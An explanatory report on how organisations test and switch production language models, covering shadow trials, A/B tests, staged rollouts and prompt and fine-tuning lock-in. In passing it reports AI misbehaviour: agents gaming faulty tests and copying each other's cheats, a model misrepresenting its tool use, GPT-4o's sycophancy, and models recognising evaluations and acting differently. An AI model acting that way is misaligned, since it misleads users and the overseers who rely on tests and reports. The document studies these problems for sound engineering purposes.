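In Verint's case, the grader was a Claude model, as were the incumbent, Claude 3 Haiku, and the highest-scoring candidate, Claude 4.5 Haiku. If the grader favoured Claude models, Qwen and Nova beat the incumbent despite that bias, which makes Verint's choice look safer. Claude 4.5 Haiku's first place is less certain, because the same bias could have raised its score. Casey and colleagues acknowledge the risk of using a single grader, though they expect that giving it the correct answers reduced the problem. Other organisations can choose a grader unrelated to either model, and have people mark a sample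 from each model separately to see whether the grader's error rates differ.

### Why agents are harder to shadow

The comparison described so far assumes that a model gives one answer to each request. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a customer database or a payment system. If a customer asks for a refund and both models issue one, the customer gets paid twice. The harness therefore has to block the candidate's actions, but then the candidate doesn't receive the results it needs for its next step.

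The candidate's path also soon departs from the incumbent's. If the two choose the same action 95% of the time at each step, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of runs still match after 20 steps, and 8% match after 50. The candidate's different path may still be valid, since there may be several good ways to arrange a refund, but the log no longer contains the results of the candidate's queries. A long conversation has the same problem, because the customer's second message responds to the incumbent's first answer.

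The simplest remedy is to replay recorded tool replies. If the candidate looks up the same order as the incumbent did, it receives the same record. This is accurate and takes few resources, but it fails as soon as the candidate makes a request that the incumbent never made. Replaying only the runs that match would leave out the differences between the models that the trial is meant to examine.

Another option is to use a second model to generate the missing replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 120,000 coding sessions by its staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A separate model compared real and simulated runs to identify the real one. It chose wrongly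 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, about what guessing would produce. However, the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, and a realistic reply can still differ from what the actual system would have returned.

Few companies have such complete records, but simulation can help even when records are less complete. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank Nubank simulates customers as well as tools. To find a replacement for GPT-5.2 in an agent that handles bank cards, they tested 29 configurations of other models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They picked a Qwen model that left fewer conversations incomplete but failed to retrieve information about a card's status 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. They improved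 the prompt to address this weakness before testing the model with customers. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points.

Nubank's simulated customers were much wordier than real ones. Only 22% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Four earlier versions of the agent ranked the same in simulated and real conversations, except that the middle two were swapped. Four versions are too few to establish how reliable the ranking is, but simulation seems good enough to eliminate poor candidates. The simulation did not test Nubank's actual systems, including their speed and any lasting effects of the agent's actions. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulator to the agent.

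A tester can also restart the candidate from states that the incumbent reached. For example, the harness loads everything that happened up to step 12 and has the candidate produce only step 13. A run of 20 steps then yields 20 comparisons, and the two models' runs can't diverge because each comparison covers a single step. But this tests the candidate only in situations that the incumbent reached. If the incumbent always checks the order number first, the trial won't show what happens later when the candidate skips that check.

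In their main study, Williams and colleagues used this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They then estimated how often the newer model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about its use of tools, and compared the estimates with what happened after release. OpenAI expects the method to work for any property of a model in use, so it would also suit an organisation that wants to compare the quality of answers.

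Replay predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts covered some of the same types, and on those replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

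Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Changes in what users asked mattered less, since with a perfect copy of the product the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This gives organisations planning a shadow trial a reason to run the candidate with the same harness, tools and settings it would have after the switch.

An organisation with no logs of its own can replay public conversations instead, but the results will be somewhat less accurate. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic.

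Any trial of this kind is likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of one million. Smaller trials can also miss more frequent failures. If a candidate handles 2,000 requests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which would be about 8,000 failures a month at Verint's volume.

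### Whether real requests stop a model from recognising a test

A trial can also mislead if the candidate detects the test and behaves differently. Ordinary tests are easy to detect. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations, many of them from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

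Replayed conversations looked much more like real use. Their rates on this measure, and on two others that tracked how often the model's written reasoning mentioned tests or oversight, were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. Using real requests therefore seems to remove most of the clues, at least for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat.

Newer models may be more alert to being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes more broadly how the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The 96% figure does not contradict OpenAI's result, because it comes from an evaluation and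 there is no matching figure for ordinary requests. A model can also consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is.

For someone choosing a model, it matters more whether suspicion of being tested changes the model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it improved or worsened. Reading the model's written reasoning won't settle this either, because Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always mention such awareness.

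The risk probably varies with the job. A model that suspects a test can't easily become better at answering questions about a failed payment, but it might be more careful about deleting files or exceeding its permissions. Agents are therefore the harder case here too. Their shadow trials also often depend on simulated tools, and an implausible reply from a tool can reveal the trial. OpenAI checks its forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic after release. Any organisation can do the same by comparing a candidate's shadow scores with its scores on the first real work it receives.

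## Randomised trials and gradual switching

In an A/B test, unlike a shadow trial, some people act on the candidate's answers. The organisation randomly assigns users or tasks to the incumbent or the candidate and compares the outcomes. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything but the model, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the model.

Because some people now receive the candidate's mistakes, organisations usually run the shadow trial first.

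### What users' reactions add

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a trial comparing a newly trained chat model with the one in production, with about 6,700 users in each group over three weeks. The share of users who came back the next day was 2.15 percentage points higher with the new model, but people spent no more time talking to it.

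Users' reactions can contradict the graders. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests chat models for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each trial lasts a week, and typically 10% of traffic goes to the new version and 10% to the current one. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased use. The clearest failure was version 12, although an automated grader had preferred its answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high score. In the trial, the number of people using the product barely changed, but they used it 2.9% less. Meta had trained the model too heavily to score well with that kind of grader, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

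In a similar case described in *DIAL* (2025), developers fine-tuned chatbot models to cause fewer problems in conversation, but an A/B test showed that the new models caused more.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) argue that simulated users are cheaper than real ones but can replace them only under assumptions that need checking against human data. They find these assumptions hardest to defend where simulation would save the most, and long-term outcomes add to the difficulty.

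### How many tasks a trial needs

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two success rates. The number of tasks in each group is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference that the trial should detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five.

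Suppose the incumbent succeeds at 80% of tasks and the organisation wants to know if the candidate succeeds at only 79%. Then p is 0.795, d is 0.01, and each group needs about 25,600 tasks. Detecting a five-point fall would take only 1,100 tasks per group, while detecting a half-point fall would take about 100,000. The paired comparison in a shadow trial could detect the one-point fall with about 5,900 requests if the models disagreed as often as in the earlier example.

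At Verint's volume of 5.3 million interactions a month, 51,200 tasks arrive in about seven hours. A firm with 200 tasks a day would need more than eight months, and a provider might retire one of the models before the trial ended. Running more copies of the models would not shorten this firm's trial, because it has too few customers.

The firm may not need so much certainty, though. The 5% standard favours keeping the current model, which makes sense when switching is expensive. If switching costs almost nothing, the firm can pick whichever model did better in the trial. With 5,000 tasks in each group and the same one-point difference, it would pick the better model about 89% of the time.

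The formula also assumes that every task is independent, but the same user often brings several. Zhou and colleagues describe a trial that would have taken one week by the standard formula and needed four once they allowed for repeat visits. A common correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's results. With ten tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, the 25,600 tasks become about 49,000.

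A team that checks the results ten times as they come in, and stops at the first significant difference, raises its chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. It can avoid this by fixing the length of the trial in advance or by using statistics designed for repeated checks.

### Raising the candidate's share in steps

In a staged rollout, the organisation gives the candidate a growing share of real work, for example 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100%. Software usually converts each user's ID into a number and picks the model from that number, so the same person keeps the same model between visits. The organisation sets limits in advance and sends everyone back to the incumbent if the candidate crosses one.

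tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* suggests limits such as a 40% increase in the time taken by the slowest 1% of answers, or a 5% jump in refusals. tianpan.co's *Canary Deploys for LLM Upgrades* recommends holding each stage for 12 to 24 hours and going further only if the candidate at least matches the incumbent on checks such as whether other software can read its answers. These are rules of thumb, and the last one is too strict if a team applies it literally. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would fall slightly short about half the time by chance.

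The table describes one day at each stage, assuming an organisation with Verint's volume and an incumbent that succeeds 80% of the time. The third column gives the smallest fall in the success rate that would be detectable with 80% power from that day's results.

| Candidate's share | Tasks per day | Smallest fall a day would usually reveal | Extra failures per day if the candidate is 10 points worse |
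|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,770 | 2.7 points | 177 |
| 10% | 17,700 | 0.9 points | 1,770 |
| 50% | 88,300 | 0.5 points | 8,830 |
| 100% | 176,700 | no comparison | 17,670 |

An organisation can catch serious faults in the first stage, while they affect few people, but it can detect small ones only in later stages, when more people are using the new model. Once everyone has switched, there is no group left for comparison, so a careful organisation keeps a small group on the old model for a while.

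Users who stay on the incumbent model have to be measured over the same period as users given the candidate. If this week's results for the candidate were compared with last week's for the incumbent, a difference could be due to a holiday, a price rise or a new kind of customer rather than the change of model. For this reason, *SAGE* (2026), which describes repeated trials of new prompts, compares users who have each new prompt with users who have the current prompt during the same period.

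The organisation must also keep the incumbent model available in case it needs to switch back. This costs little if it pays for the model by use, but engineers must keep the old prompt too, because a prompt tuned for the candidate may not suit the incumbent. tianpan.co recommends making it possible to switch back in under five minutes by changing settings, since teams tend to wait too long when the process is laborious. Switching back is no longer possible once the provider retires the incumbent. Verint could have returned to its incumbent only briefly, because that model was near retirement.

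An organisation that can reliably return to its old model can decide to switch based on weaker evidence, because a mistake would mean days of worse service instead of years. However, restoring the old model does not undo what the candidate model did in the meantime. Payments it made are not reversed, and files it deleted may be unrecoverable.

### Why a clean trial says little about rare disasters

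If a disaster happens on average once in every 1/p tasks, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 / n

After n tasks without a disaster, an organisation can be 95% confident that the true disaster rate is below 3/n. To show that a model causes a disaster less than once in a million tasks, it needs three million tasks without one. If its monitoring detects only half of all disasters, it needs six million tasks with none detected.

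In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to published safety tests. A model that does something harmful once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time. The same test would miss a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts only 0.5% of the time. Ordinary trials are therefore good evidence about common failures, but no affordable trial of this kind can rule out very rare ones.

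This gives the incumbent an advantage unrelated to its quality. After a year at Verint's volume, an incumbent has handled about 64 million tasks, and if none ended in disaster, its disaster rate is probably below one in 21 million. A candidate with 1% of that traffic would need almost five years to reach three million tasks, compared with 17 days after a complete switch. Most of the evidence about a candidate's rare failures therefore arrives after it has taken over, and an owner who insists that it first match the incumbent's record will never switch.

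Deliberate attacks can provide evidence faster than ordinary prompts. Kaur describes a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign does not succeed against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds that much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if a dangerous model failed once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. The campaign's success rates are invented, and real testers rarely know theirs. Also, when an expert sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last, they count as only one trial.

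The 3/n rule covers failures that the organisation knows to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next task will produce a type of failure testers have not yet seen. Their method stays valid however often a tester checks the result. They tried it on about 5,000 records of real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. A 10% chance is still high for an agent with access to important systems.

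All of these calculations need many separate tasks. A job that consists of a few large decisions doesn't supply them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used A/B testing and expert review before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the results of each test.

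The A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users, and the results were good. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the candidate known internally as HH beat several others, and that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

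Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour was "slightly off". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so the experts had only their impressions to set against favourable numbers, and the company relied on the numbers.

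| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The trial failed because OpenAI measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong answer with greater statistical confidence. The training made this worse, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge the model. As with Meta's version 12, a good score was therefore weak evidence that the model was better. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

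OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. This seems right after such an episode, but people who have worked with one model for a year may find any successor slightly off, so a veto based on impressions could keep the existing model in place. Experts who compare the two models without knowing which is which would give more useful warnings.

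The second lesson is that withdrawing a faulty model can take days. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version, far longer than the five minutes that engineers aim for, because it wanted to keep the service stable. Recognising the problem took even longer. About four days passed between the end of the rollout and the end of the withdrawal, and OpenAI says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Holding the update at 10% for those days would have exposed roughly a tenth as many people, and public complaints would probably still have revealed the fault. Even so, four days is very fast compared with replacing a chief executive. Disney, for example, reversed its 2020 choice of chief executive in 2022.

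Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the restored version, GG, was itself too flattering, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An organisation can only return to a model it has, and if that model shares the candidate's fault, comparing the two will make the fault look smaller than it is.

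### When one group affects the other

An A/B test also assumes that the model given to one group doesn't affect the other group's results. Statisticians call such an effect interference.

It can happen through shared staff. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes trials that assigned customers at random, while a single pool of staff took over difficult cases from both groups. Sharing staff keeps conditions equal, but it can hide the extra work a candidate creates. Suppose the incumbent passes 20% of customers to staff and the candidate passes 30%. In an evenly split trial, staff receive 25% of customers. Waiting times look the same in both groups because everyone waits in the same queue, but a full switch would give staff 50% more work than before the trial.

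AI agents that share files or messages can affect one another more directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at a particular test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

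Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's previous code, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These teams produced their own cheats, so some of that gap could come from differences between problems. But when Vaid wrote the record and changed only the number of accepted cheats in it, going from none to one still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% rate was higher than the 7% for agents working alone mainly because the team instructions said that code which passes the tests is accepted.

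Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. The agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. No agent copied the cheat on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

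How agents respond to an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after one accepted cheat. A company that replaces its agents gradually will have a mixed fleet, but all the agents in each live team or network ran the same model, so what would happen in a mixed fleet is an inference.

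If the candidate cheats and the incumbent copies it, the two groups' results converge and the difference between them is lost. If the shared record is already full of the incumbent's accepted cheats, a candidate that behaves well when working alone may look bad, or look good if the company counts passed tests as success. Starting small may not contain the damage either. A single cheater among 256 agents is 0.4% of the fleet, less than the usual first stage of a rollout.

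Restoring the incumbent would also leave the candidate's code in the shared record, where the incumbent could read it. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell only from 96% to 68%. Removing the code might work better, though Vaid did not test this.

A company can avoid much of this interference by assigning whole teams to one model or the other and giving each team a separate record, but it then has fewer independent results. If each team has 16 agents and the correlation between teammates' results is 0.5, the correction for repeated users multiplies the number of tasks needed in each group by 8.5, from 25,600 to about 218,000.

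## How prompts, software and fine-tuning tie an application to one model

A better model may still not work in an existing application. Over months of use, engineers adjust their prompts, code and fine-tuning data to the current model, and some of those adjustments suit only that model. An engineer can change the model's name in a minute, but the organisation may have to redo its fine-tuning.

### Names, settings and prompts

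In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined how developers changed open-source applications after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced a model's retirement. In 94% of cases, they had to edit program code because they had written the model's name into it instead of keeping it in a settings file. The name was usually in one file, but 26% of the changes involved three or more files.

Changing the model's name in the code is not always enough, because the new model may reject the old settings. Some models no longer accept the old setting for limiting answer length, or any change to temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Requests then fail until someone edits them. Failed requests can also be hard to spot. One application that identified animal breeds returned a fixed answer whenever a request failed, so after its model was retired it labelled every animal a golden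 retriever.

Prompts create a less visible tie. Each time an engineer adds a line to correct a mistake, the prompt fits that model's behavior slightly better. *The Model Migration Playbook* (tianpan.co) calls this co-adaptation and warns that a prompt can depend on how one model interprets instructions, even if nobody intended it to.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4-32k affected Tursio, which had built its software on that model. The software lets people search company databases in plain English. It turns each question into database operations such as filtering and sorting, and makes an average of 33 model calls per question. All of Tursio's tests passed on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, 98% passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

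The failures included these:

- A question about a trend "over time" needs results in date order. GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step unless the prompt asked for it.
- Both new models treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time, which it was not.
- GPT-4.5-preview added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not process.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 explains the first failure. The model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors and is less likely to infer unstated rules. Tursio's old prompt for finding filters had three short instructions and some examples. The new one specified the exact output format, told the model to infer columns that a question only implied, and said what to return if there was no filter. Engineers rewrote the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, and every test then passed on GPT-4.1.

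Tursio's release process runs the tests automatically, so a 2% failure rate was enough to break it. Strict testing makes sense when an application makes so many calls. If a model got one call in a thousand wrong, and any wrong call spoiled the answer, about 3% of questions would go wrong at 33 calls per question (1 − 0.999³³). Users might not notice these errors, because a table in the wrong order can still look correct.

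The comparison favours the incumbent, GPT-4-32k. Engineers had adjusted the prompts until it passed every test, so the tests could show another model matching it or doing worse, but not doing better. The later score of 100% on GPT-4.1 has the same weakness. Tripathi and colleagues accept that such tests protect only the current workload, and the team wrote another 110 questions based on customers' use. The team's first migration took a couple of months, and the new procedure cut that to a couple of weeks.

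Casey and colleagues found at Verint that prompts don't always need this much work. Verint's model works from documents supplied with the question, which probably leaves it fewer unstated rules to infer.

### Why a better model still gets old cases wrong

A new model can fail questions that its predecessor answered correctly, even when nobody has fitted a prompt to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave successive versions of small open models the same questions. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 7.5 points, but Qwen3 failed 180 of the 3,437 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

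Some of those regressions on individual questions will be due to chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, allowed for this by asking the same two Qwen versions 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Qwen3 did reliably better than the older version on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and its average score rose by 2.8 points. On a typical question that changed, the number of correct answers out of ten moved by nine, which is far too much to be luck. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a law firm that relied on the average could have chosen the wrong model. Both models are small, and the rates may differ for the largest ones.

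Asking each question only once is an unreliable way to detect such changes. When Cacioli compared two Llama versions, this method missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it detected were noise. Cacioli estimates that asking each question three times would be enough for fairly reliable scores.

Developers can train a new model to keep more of the old one's correct answers, which is called a backward-compatible update. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, did this with a small set of extra weights, which cut regressions by up to 40% on multiple-choice questions and 27% on summaries. But Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, note that protecting a classifier's old categories may leave it worse at new ones. These methods also require training the new model, which most customers of a hosted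 model can't do.

A customer could keep both models and send the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases, and accuracy clearly improved in only one. Using the old model for a request may avoid a regression, but it may also lose an improvement. No single warning sign identified the risky requests across all tasks.

### Parsers, tools and the harness

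Many applications pass a model's answer to a parser, which is code that extracts the parts other software needs. According to tianpan.co, a new model can break the parser by putting code-block markers around its data, spelling out numbers, or adding an introductory sentence. A strict parser rejects such answers even though a person would understand them. Engineers then have to change the parser or tell the model more precisely what to produce, which is usually quick if the application reports the error.

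If the model uses tools, engineers also write a definition of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the information it needs. A vague definition that works with the current model may lead a candidate to choose the wrong tool or supply a date in the wrong format. Some applications also depend on a provider's software. OpenAI's Assistants API, for example, managed conversations and tools for applications until OpenAI shut it down in August 2026. Kim points out that developers leaving it had to rewrite code, not just change the model's name.

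Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-management company Box, thinks the harness affects results more than the choice among leading models does. Kus says in Marshall (2026), *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with and then find that a new one "just maybe acts differently". Box therefore tests models and harnesses in combination.

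Testing every model with every harness is sensible but expensive, since five models and four harnesses make 20 combinations. Testing every candidate in the incumbent's harness costs less but favours the incumbent. If Kus is right that the leading models are close in quality, switching between them brings less benefit, and even modest rebuilding could outweigh that benefit.

### Stored embeddings

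An application that searches documents often stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts a user's question into another embedding and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings. Different embedding models use different numbers for the same meaning, so comparing an old embedding with a new one is meaningless. An organisation that changes its embedding model must recalculate the embedding of every stored passage.

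tianpan.co warns that a model migration makes the entire index incompatible, but this is true only if the embedding model changes. Most applications use a separate model to write answers, and they can replace that one without touching the index. They do then depend on two models that a provider might retire.

Recalculating an index takes computing time but little judgement if the organisation has kept the original documents. Checking the new search results takes more judgement. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines individual searches that get worse when an independently trained retriever replaces the existing one. Researchers have trained new embedding models to stay comparable with old ones, which avoids the recalculation, but a customer can't add this compatibility to a model that lacks it.

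### Why fine-tuning binds most tightly

Engineers can rewrite a prompt for another model, but they can't rewrite a change in weights. A common method of fine-tuning, called LoRA, leaves a layer's original weights, W, alone and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables of numbers, B and A:

output = (W + BA) × input

One low-rank correction used to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B contains 17.4 million numbers, about 1% as many as the model's 1.7 billion weights. Training fits the correction to that model's weights and to the inputs that reach them from earlier layers. Both are different in a new model, so the same correction has a different effect. If the layers differ in number or shape, the correction may not load.

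In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when fine-tuning is copied to a new model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately for each of 19 people to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film, and it chose the right tag 58.9% of the time. When they copied the corrections learned in fine-tuning to a later release with the same structure, accuracy fell to 51.6%, and the new model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. A correction trained only on other people's data scored 44.5%, so copying kept about half the benefit of personal training.

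If the organisation still has the original examples, training the new model on them restores the accuracy. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReLoRA* that a provider would need about 8,000 hours of processor time to retrain 2,000 fine-tuned services, or four hours each. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $24,000, or $12 per service. The specialists who prepare the examples, adjust the training and test the results probably cost most organisations much more.

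PayPal has reduced its use of fine-tuning, partly because "when there's a new model, you have to now fine-tune again", as Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, told VentureBeat. Zhang said that fine-tuning also takes a specialist team, and that fine-tuning a small, fast model for a shopping agent had improved accuracy, but not enough.

PayPal now keeps more of its knowledge outside the model. It gave an internal data assistant written definitions, query patterns and procedures for analysis, and accuracy rose by 52 points with the same model, according to *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy* (Plumb, 2026). Another model could use the same material, but the result only shows how much it helped the existing one.

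Giving a model written material doesn't suit every job. C3 AI, a business software company, has its own system for describing data, which public training data does not cover. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models that could look up information about the system passed only 11% of C3 AI's coding tests. Agents with tools reached about 60% but took roughly two minutes to respond. A company in that position may reasonably choose fine-tuning and accept being tied to one model. Few applications seem to be in that position, since only 2% of the migrations Kim examined involved fine-tuning. Those migrations needed by far the most new code.

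### What gateways, optimisers and coding agents can loosen

A gateway is software between an organisation's applications and the model providers. It lets engineers send requests to a different model by changing one line, so the applications are no longer tied to one model's name. It can also handle some differences in settings between models. Many developers seem to switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel in which models have a "half-life" of six weeks and most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old.

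However, traffic can shift even if few existing applications migrate, because new applications start with new models and a few heavy users can account for much of the total. In Marshall's survey, only 13% of those whose companies had replaced a model in a working application said the switch was close to a configuration change. A gateway does not rewrite prompts, repair parsers or repeat fine-tuning. Tetrate, which sells software that picks a model for each request, says its customers first try automatic selection with one team and expand its use only if answers stay as good and costs fall. A gateway may help mainly by making such trials easy to run.

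Automatic prompt optimisers can also tie an application to one model. They try a prompt on test cases, have a model suggest changes and keep the versions that score best. The resulting prompts often help other models too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimised for one model improved another's play in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% on a test of logical inference, and *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found the largest gains on the model for which the prompt was optimised. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts to a minimum and found that most still worked on other models, but one made for a Qwen model failed on all five others.

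It therefore makes sense to rerun the optimiser for each candidate model. Doing so can overwrite instructions that matter, so *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) starts from the old prompt and tries to protect the parts that work. An optimiser also needs test cases with known answers, so an organisation that never wrote any cannot use one.

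Coding agents can do more of the migration. An agent can find every use of the old model's name, change the settings, rewrite the parser and tool definitions, and revise each prompt that fails a test. It could also rerun fine-tuning if the organisation has kept the training examples. Developers already use AI for this work. Of the code changes that Kim collected, 43% credited a coding assistant as co-author. Text and code written for one model will probably keep getting easier to rebuild for another as agents improve.

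The agent still needs a way to check whether the application works as well as before. Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions in Kim's data mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests. Without tests, an agent can get an application running again but with worse answers. An agent given tests may satisfy them without doing the job, as many did in Vaid's experiments, so some tests should be hidden from it.

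### Adding old fine-tuning to a new model

Instead of repeating its fine-tuning, an organisation can try to move the change in weights to the new model:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base model + (old fine-tuned model − old base model)

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this with two versions of Meta's Llama 8B. They took the change that had taught Llama 3.0 to follow instructions and added it to the basic version of Llama 3.1, with no further training. The scores are percentages:

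| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1, basic version | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 with the change from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1, with its own fine-tuning | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

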